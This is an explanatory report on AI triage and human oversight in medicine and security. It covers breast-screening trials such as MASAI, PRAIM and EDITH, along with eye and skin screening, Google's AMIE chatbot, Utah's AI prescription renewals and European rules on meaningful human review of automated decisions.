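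The TSA has expanded the service anyway. FOX 13 Seattle's *TSA adding Touchless ID to speed up airport security lines* (2026) reported plans for 65 airports by the spring of 2026. In June the agency also began testing self-service gates at Charlotte, North Carolina, where travellers scan their own documents and the gate compares their faces. The Points Guy counted eight such lanes and reported that officers stay nearby to make sure only cleared passengers get through. The gates closely resemble the British passport gates, and they too need officers who are free to take referrals.

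## Breast cancer screening

Breast screening provides the best field evidence on what happens when an AI assesses a case before a person does. Several programmes have tried AI on very large numbers of women, and many of the cancers that screening misses are found within a few years.

### Double reading

Most organised programmes in Europe use double reading, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Two radiologists independently read the same exam, usually two X-ray images of each breast. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting or a third reader normally decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

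*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 201,079 German women whose exams radiologists read without AI. For every 1,000 women, the radiologists sent 109 exams to a consensus conference, recalled 38 women, recommended a biopsy for ten and found cancer in six.

A second reader catches cancers that the first misses. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) report that the average German radiologist flagged 87% of the cancers that the two readers found between them. This means that about a quarter of those cancers were flagged by only one reader. But a second reader doubles the work, and Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that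 nearly all of it goes into exams that turn out to be normal.

### Three ways to put the AI first

A programme can use the AI's score to decide whether an exam gets one reader or two. A person still reads every exam, so this is closer to human sign-off than to selective deferral. The AI can instead clear low-scoring exams by itself, which is the "rule-out" layout described earlier. Or it can decide the exams with the lowest and highest scores and leave the rest to a radiologist, which Leibig and colleagues call decision referral.

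| Use of AI | Low score | Middling score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | One reader | One reader | Two readers |
| Clearing | No reader | Two readers | Two readers |
| Decision referral | AI clears it | Radiologist decides | AI flags it |
| AI as second reader | One reader and the AI | One reader and the AI | One reader and the AI |

In the last row, a radiologist reads every exam, the AI gives its own verdict in place of the second radiologist, and people settle the disagreements. This is not deferral, although news reports often treat it as the same thing. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This use of AI can save at most half of the readings because one radiologist always remains, so letting the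 AI clear exams can save more.

### Decision referral on old mammograms

Leibig and colleagues tested decision referral on records from the German programme. In the main setting, they set the lower threshold so that the AI would wrongly clear about 3% of cancers, and the upper one so that it would wrongly flag about 2% of normal exams. They tested these thresholds on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

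| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set to clear more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to catch more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone did worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the two together did better than the radiologist alone on both, because the AI's score could be used to identify exams on which the AI was more accurate than the radiologist.

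However, the comparison is with a single radiologist. Decision referral here replaces one of the two readers in double reading, while CoDoC, the add-on described earlier, could replace the whole process. The records also contain only cancers that at least one of the original readers flagged, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the test would not show any cancers the AI might find that both readers had missed. If both readers relied on the same software, both would miss the roughly 3% of cancers that it clears.

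The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI, including the wrong ones. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and later put a version of decision referral into German clinics, with a radiologist still reading every exam.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested sorting. It was the first randomised trial to put AI into a screening programme, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Four sites enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned half to AI-supported screening and half to ordinary double reading. The analysis excluded 19 of the women.

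In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of exams went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, but radiologists made every decision to clear or recall someone. In both groups, they held a consensus meeting on just under 4% of exams.

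*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which was mainly a check that AI support had not reduced detection. For the final analysis, which HealthDay (2026) summarised, the researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screening rounds. The table combines the final analysis with the full trial's detection rates and with the numbers of readings from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

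| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists therefore did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no loss of specificity. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a replay of old records would be.

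### Why the trial does not establish fewer interval cancers

Interval cancers matter because they include cancers that screening missed, along with some that grew quickly afterwards. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* and The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases* both reported this as a reduction.

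MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether AI support made screening much worse. In such a trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable. The method passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that limit. AI support passed in MASAI with an interval that reached 1.18, so the limit must have been at least that high. Showing a reduction would require the whole interval to lie below 1.

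The rates imply roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11 women. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The true effect of AI could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from about 62 fewer to 32 more per 100,000 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the 12% difference non-significant.

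Reports also emphasised that the AI group had fewer dangerous interval cancers. It had 75 invasive cancers against 89 in the control group, 38 large ones against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. These categories overlap, so the three differences are not independent evidence. Even the largest difference, in aggressive subtypes, would occur by chance about one time in nine on a rough calculation. The pattern is encouraging, but a larger trial would have to confirm it.

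We should be careful about treating the higher sensitivity as stronger evidence of a benefit. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall. If the AI group had had the same number of interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement comes from the additional cancers found at screening.

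Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or after the two years, or never. Finding a cancer two years sooner can save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms, which doctors call overdiagnosis, exposes her to unnecessary treatment. The European panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. The panel is probably right about many of them, though later screening rounds will provide better evidence.

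### Routing and marks came together

MASAI removed the second reader from most exams and also showed radiologists the AI's marks. The trial tested both changes together against double reading, so it cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of detection support.

Routing alone would probably have lowered detection slightly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI on Norwegian exams, and the software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. The rest, about one in eight, would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule. The software also gave its top score to 45% of the interval cancers, which Norwegian radiologists had not caught at screening. The software's marks on such exams are a plausible source of the extra detections.

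A hospital that copied the routing rule but switched off the marks could not rely on MASAI's results. The trial also does not support letting the software clear exams by itself, because a radiologist read every exam. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final analysis, said that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

A newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the Norwegian cancers found at screening, so the same rule would leave fewer of them to a single reader, but the newer version was no better at identifying interval cancers.

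### PRAIM and the "normal" label

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann et al.) is much larger but was not randomised. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could use Vara's software or keep their usual image viewer.

Vara's software labeled the 57% of exams it rated least suspicious as "normal", and radiologists saw this label in their worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the exam without help. If the radiologist called it unsuspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. The software showed no result for the remaining exams.

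The software's safety net preserves the radiologist's independent first judgement, but the normal label is visible from the start and may encourage automation bias.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The safety net seems to account for most of the increase. Radiologists saw its alert on 2,233 exams and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that readers would otherwise have missed, though the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

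More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which may never become invasive. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI, and PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams that the software had labelled normal. The software also assessed the control group's exams without showing radiologists the results, and they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams that would have been labelled normal. The rates are 13 and 23 per 100,000. The label may have made radiologists less thorough, although they recalled slightly more of these women when they could see it (1.2% against 1.1%), which we would not expect if they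 were simply following it. The gap could also reflect chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total, or differences between the radiologists.

The label did make them faster. The median reading time was 16 seconds for exams labelled normal, 30 seconds for those without an answer and 99 seconds for safety-net exams. MASAI's 44% saving is in the number of readings. The saving in time was probably smaller, because the readings it avoided were of lower-scoring exams, which are probably quicker to read.

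### How the radiologists' choices may bias PRAIM

PRAIM's radiologists chose a viewer for each exam and could see whether it was labelled normal before choosing. Some read the exams labelled normal with Vara's software and then switched to their old viewer for the others. They switched because the old viewers could enlarge all four images together, which Vara's software could not do at first, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program.

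As a result, the AI group contained more easy exams. The software rated 59.4% of exams in the AI group normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Cancers were probably rarer in the AI group, which would hide part of any improvement in detection. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis with one that gave more weight to exams with a similar chance of ending up in either group. They estimated that chance from who the readers were and whether the AI had rated the exam normal.

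| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but it changed the results substantially, more than doubling the gap in detection and turning a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It also cannot correct for choices that depended on factors it didn't include. The adjusted figures still understate the benefit of the AI if radiologists moved the most worrying of the unlabelled exams to their old viewer, but could overstate it if they turned to the AI when an exam puzzled them.

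Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks, and the results held up well. In one check, they replaced the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect, and detection differed by 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so they could not rule out a bias large enough to explain a good part of the 17.6% increase in detection. PRAIM is good evidence that the software works in ordinary clinics, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

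### Clearing exams without a reader

In both MASAI and PRAIM, most of the remaining reading work went into exams that the AI rated unremarkable. Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the exams labelled normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher and the recall rate 15% lower than in the control group.

On these figures, clearing the labelled exams would have missed only the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them. But the model accounts only for cancers that somebody found. A radiologist who spends 16 seconds on an exam labelled normal may also miss a cancer, and only follow-up can show how many such cancers there were.

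A prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this arrangement, and Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in March 2026. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, radiologists following the AI strategy would read only exams that Transpara scored above 7. Two radiologists with AI support read these exams, and the rest counted as normal without a human reading.

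The trial applied both this strategy and standard double reading to every exam, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. This paired design allows a precise comparison because both strategies are tested on the same cancers. It also meant that radiologists still examined the mammograms that the AI had cleared, so no woman's screening depended on the AI alone.

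The abstract, reproduced in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, reports that the strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the recall rate rose by 14.8%, so the strategy did not meet the trial's non-inferiority criterion for recalls. Both increases occurred with ordinary digital mammography. There, the strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and apparently recalled about 13 more women, or roughly eight for each additional cancer. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

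Clearing exams can only remove recalls, so the higher recall rate must have come from the exams that radiologists did read. Those radiologists had AI support and knew that the software had already removed the least suspicious two-thirds, so they may have become more inclined to suspect cancer. The PRAIM model's prediction of fewer recalls rested partly on the assumption that radiologists would treat the remaining exams as before.

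AI support doesn't always increase recalls. After Denmark introduced it, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screens and cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. These figures compare two periods, so other changes in the programme may have contributed. Programmes that want to clear exams automatically should still plan for recalls to rise or fall, and for the possibility that radiologists who seldom see a clearly normal exam may lose skill.

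Some of the exams that AI clears will contain cancers. Yao and Chae describe a study of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis exams in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. As discussed earlier, radiologists might make up for that loss by finding more cancers in the exams they still read, but this would not help a woman whose cancer the AI had missed.

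### The EDITH trial in Britain

The UK has begun a trial large enough to answer some of these questions. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. In February 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would start that April with five AI systems. But the first women joined in November 2026, at Cambridge, and the trial will use four systems, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

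The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three arms:

- **Control:** two readers, without AI.
- **AI as second reader:** one person reads the exam, and the AI then looks for cancers that the person may have missed.
- **AI first:** the AI rates the likelihood of cancer. One person reads the exam if it is low and two do if it is high, and they know the AI's rating.

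Disagreements go to arbitration by a third expert or a panel. In the AI-first arm, all exams with a very high score also go to arbitration. A person reads every exam in every arm, so EDITH will provide no direct evidence about clearing exams without a human reader.

EDITH avoids PRAIM's main weakness because it randomly assigns whole clinic days to an arm, so readers cannot choose when to use the AI. Its two AI arms also differ usefully, because the reader judges before the AI in only one of them. But the AI-first arm, like MASAI, combines routing with information that may sway the reader, so it will not isolate the effect of routing either.

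The researchers will count one more cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. The recall limit could be hard to meet. In MASAI's interim analysis, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, a difference of two per 1,000. The increase in Córdoba was much larger.

Results on interval cancers will take longer, because British women have three years between screenings. EDITH should measure these cancers much more precisely than MASAI did, because it has about four times as many women in each arm. If it found the same 12% difference at MASAI's rates, the confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 1.02, before allowing for the random assignment by clinic day. The longer gap between screenings should add more cancers and narrow that range, so EDITH might show whether the reduction reported in headlines is real.

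The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial, but its president, Stephen Harden, said it "won't be a quick fix" for staff shortages (LBC, *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*). Recruitment to the trial runs until November 2028, and more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, so many of those retiring will have left before a national programme could act on the results.

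The saving in staff time may also be smaller than the publicity implies. NHS England hopes AI will free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. The programme screens about 2.1 million women a year, and the German radiologists who used Vara's software spent about 50 seconds on an average exam. At that speed, removing every second reading would save around 29,000 hours a year, which is fewer than 20 full-time jobs, or about two hours a week for each of 300 specialists. British readers may take longer per exam, which would make the saving larger.

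## Diagnosis and prescribing outside breast screening

A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a mammogram, eye photograph or X-ray can check the same image. But when a chatbot interviews a patient, the doctor who takes over depends on the evidence its questions produced.

| Task | What the AI may settle | What goes to a clinician | What the clinician can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | "No disease" on a clear photograph | All other photographs | The same photographs |
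| Chest X-rays | A normal report when it is very confident | All other X-rays | The same X-ray |
| Skin lesions | Discharge of low-risk patients | All other patients | The same photographs, or the skin |
| Consultations | Which questions to ask | Every diagnosis and treatment plan | The conversation and the AI's notes |
| Prescription renewals | Nothing at first, approvals later | Every doubtful request | The AI's record and the prescription history |

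### Eye screening for diabetes

Diabetic retinopathy causes no symptoms until retinal damage is advanced, so health services regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015) reports that Scotland's programme began in 2003 and has used automatic grading since 2011. Photographs need no human grading if they are clear and the software finds no retinopathy. Human graders look at all the others, including blurred ones.

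Scottish evaluations found this safe and cost-effective. Goatman, Charnley and colleagues tested similar software on 8,271 screening visits in South London (*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, 2011). One version looked only for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, and the other also looked for small bleeds and fatty deposits. The photographs from 4.2% of visits were unusable, so people would still have some work to do however good the software was. Experts decided the correct answer only where the software and the original grader disagreed, so if both had missed the same disease, the study would have counted the visit as correctly cleared.

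The rest of the UK still relies on human graders. AOP's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI in diabetic eye* (2026) reports that automated grading is not currently recommended there. But the UK National Screening Committee opened a consultation in May 2026 after reviewing new evidence, including two British studies and five from similar countries. Most of the AI products were as good as human graders at finding the more severe disease, according to the committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026). The committee considers this enough to justify testing them in working NHS clinics, to measure the effects on patients, staff and costs.

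The products differ much more in how much work they would save. On photographs from one real screening service, they flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without visible retinopathy. If 70 of every 100 people screened had no retinopathy, the best product on this measure would clear 67 of them and the worst would clear 27. For some products, the false-alarm rate also varied by up to 44 percentage points between groups of patients. A false alarm only sends a photograph to a human grader, but a programme that bought one of these products would save little work on groups with high rates, and those patients might wait longer for results.

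### Normal chest X-rays and low-risk skin lesions

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports an X-ray only when it is very confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves the rest to radiologists. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets it report without review.

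Louis Plesner and other Danish researchers tested the software in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal ones, though a busy radiologist may deliberately leave out a minor finding. Because the software was so cautious, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and would have removed less than a tenth of the radiologists' reading. Hospital patients are often ill, so the reduction could be larger in a clinic where most X-rays are normal.

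In England, some hospitals use DERM, made by Skin Analytics, for patients whom family doctors have referred urgently with suspected skin cancer. It analyses magnified photographs of moles and other lesions. Patients it rates as low-risk can go home without seeing a dermatologist, and the others continue as usual. In early versions, a dermatologist also looked at the photographs of every lesion DERM rated as low-risk. In 2025 DERM received European certification to make these decisions autonomously. The same year NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended it for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE noted that there was little evidence on how well it works for people with black or brown skin.

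Missed cancers are harder to count here than in the Danish study, because doctors seldom biopsy a lesion they consider harmless. A missed melanoma may be discovered only when the patient returns months later. The dermatologist's second look provided an earlier check, and a hospital that stops doing it routinely should probably still do it for a random sample of discharged patients.

### AMIE takes the history and a doctor decides

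AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested a version that questions the patient but leaves all individual medical advice to a doctor. It takes a general history, asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, and then gives the patient a summary to correct. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation.

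AMIE then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. For human sign-off, the supervising doctor sees both beside the full conversation. The doctor can edit them and send the message, or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The study used 60 invented cases, which actors played in text chats. Each case went to AMIE, to one of 20 doctors early in their careers, and to one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human groups followed the same rule against giving advice. Then 20 doctors with more experience supervised the results without knowing who had taken the history, and independent doctors rated the outcome.

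| Who took the history | Gave no individual advice | Warning signs covered | Top diagnosis correct | Overall result rated favourably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 90% | 64% | 82% | 68% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 92% | 52% | 63% | 43% |
| Early-career doctors | 72% | 40% | 53% | 35% |

The comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage, because they had no training in this unusual way of working. Doctors normally discuss a diagnosis during the consultation, and typing is a poor substitute for seeing the patient. AMIE's lead is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with the same clinicians in an ordinary clinic.

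The results for the supervising doctors are less encouraging. They approved AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93% of cases, but the independent raters judged the supervisor's decision right in only half of the cases. In 43% they thought the message needed different editing, and in 7% they thought there was too little information to send one. For the human groups, the raters judged the supervisor's decision right even less often, in 28% and 40% of cases.

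The supervisors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Much as in the face-matching experiments, people supervising a strong system overruled some of its correct answers. But the supervisors also removed invented details, added tests and sent some patients to more urgent care, and the ratings may not have captured all of these benefits. Vedadi and colleagues add that the supervisors had no training for the task and may have disagreed with the raters about what a good note should contain.

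Supervising AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving is uncertain because the estimate compares two different studies, and a spoken consultation may be quicker than a typed one. AMIE's notes were long and took slightly longer to review than the human groups' notes.

### AMIE with real patients

In the first test with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE told them about possible diagnoses, which the 2025 version was not allowed to do. One doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it. The appointment then went ahead as usual with another doctor, who received the conversation and a summary.

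The watching doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up in three cases. In one, AMIE had told a patient that a past operation was in the future. Eight weeks later, researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses had included the final one for 90% of them, and its first suggestion was right for 56%. Raters who did not know which plans came from AMIE found its plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective.

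The 90% figure may be somewhat too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgement of a doctor who could have read AMIE's list first. In the other 46 cases, accuracy was slightly lower but still high. The study also had no comparison group and excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints, so it is better evidence for running a larger trial than for routine use.

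Doctors reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's conversation or summary before the appointment. This did little harm because they were about to question the patient themselves. If the doctor's review were the only safeguard, as in the 2025 design, a missed review would either delay the patient's care or leave AMIE's advice unchecked.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger test, a randomised study with the American healthcare provider Included Health. Google has since announced the study's launch, but no results are available yet.

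### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a programme that lets an AI take part in decisions on renewing prescriptions, which it called the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The company involved, Doctronic, runs a medical chatbot and a network of doctors. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026), state and federal law would normally forbid this, but Utah waived its own rules and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

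The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The original list of about 190 drugs ranged from vitamin D to blood thinners.

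A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks the photograph against prescription records in Surescripts, an electronic network. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal. It passes the request to a doctor if the records conflict, the case is complicated or the answers suggest a problem. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

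The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The programme thus starts as human sign-off and becomes selective deferral. Published accounts of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors will check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The difference matters because, with 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs, many drugs would have had at most two prior checks. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among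 250 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 per 1,000.

In the first five months, all in phase one, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor for a decision. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, on the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They considered 31% of the AI's referrals overcautious. At these rates, doctors would question about 65 renewals and consider about 87 referrals overcautious per 1,000 requests.

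A second doctor looked at the renewals that the first had questioned and approved most of them, which brought the share approved by at least one doctor to 97%. This count is generous because renewals that the first doctor accepted got no second review, so the extra review could only raise the figure. The second review does show that doctors often disagree about renewals, which makes 91% look better than it would if there were always one right answer. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

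Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to fool the system might exploit. The office also had no robust evidence that patients benefited, and it plans to measure benefits in later phases.

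In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. It argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval addresses the worry about immediate danger, but not the board's point about later phases, because a renewal can be safe even when a different drug would be better.

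The state kept the programme but dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Since October 2026 it has also let an app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then reviews at least 10% of them each month. A second renewal service, from August AI, also starts with a licensed prescriber reviewing each refill beforehand, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

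### When the AI gathers the evidence

Doctors in the Utah programme judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had collected. Their agreement with the AI is evidence that it draws reasonable conclusions from that information, but much weaker evidence that the information is correct.

Suppose 100 patients ask to renew a drug that has begun to harm them, and the AI's questions bring out the side effect in 90 cases. Even a doctor who reads every record perfectly can stop only those 90 renewals. The other ten records look normal, so the doctor will approve those renewals and the programme will count ten more agreements. With eye photographs, by contrast, a careful grader who looked at every image could find disease that the software had missed.

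Selective deferral limits joint sensitivity because the doctor never sees the cases the AI closes. Human sign-off is supposed to avoid this limit, but the limit returns when the AI gathers the evidence, because the doctor doesn't see the facts the AI leaves out.

Access to the full conversation removes part of the problem. In one simulated case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor who compares the note with the conversation can catch this kind of mistake if the patient mentioned the pain. A question that AMIE never asked is much harder to notice. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, more than either human group. No good doctor would ask about all of them, but a supervisor has to work out which of the omitted ones matter and then get the answers. Several supervisors wanted more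 ways to contact the patient directly.

Images also have this problem to some degree. A photograph of one mole cannot show a melanoma elsewhere on the body, and somebody has to choose which mole to photograph. But an auditor can repeat the whole judgement from the stored image years later, whereas an auditor of a consultation can repeat only the reasoning unless they also question the patient.

The best remedy is some evidence that does not come through the AI. Surescripts provides this for the drug and dose, but not for how the patient is feeling. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether renewals should also require access to the patient's health record. That would help with missing test results, one of the things the reviewing doctors asked for. It would also set a higher standard than many human renewals meet, since Doctronic notes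 that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

A health record will not contain a side effect that the patient has never mentioned to anyone. To measure how often the AI misses such side effects, the doctors who check 5–10% of renewals in phase three could call some of those patients and ask the questions again. This would take longer than rereading the AI's record, but a few dozen calls a month would reveal errors that rereading could not.

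## Responsibility and legal requirements for a human decision

An organisation can satisfy a rule that "a person must decide" by having somebody click a button. Whether the click is a real decision depends on what the person knew and what they had the time and power to do before clicking. European and British law treat a decision as automated if human involvement is only token, so regulators there have had to work out how to distinguish token from real involvement.

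### What a reviewer needs

The most practical list of conditions for human review is in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator. A reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data, and step in while the outcome can still change. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. These conditions apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If a British service reviewed 5–10% of its decisions, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals, the ICO would regard the other 90–95% as solely automated.

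Each condition can be met formally and still fail in practice. A reviewer may have the authority to overrule the software but expect to be penalised for using it. For this reason, the ICO's earlier advice, summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), was that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised. Whether reviewers have enough time is easier to check. Someone who has to close 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including opening the file.

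Access to evidence includes being able to get information the AI did not have. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, suggests asking whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. In one of its examples, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a manager who can see the calendar knows that the worker was at the dentist.

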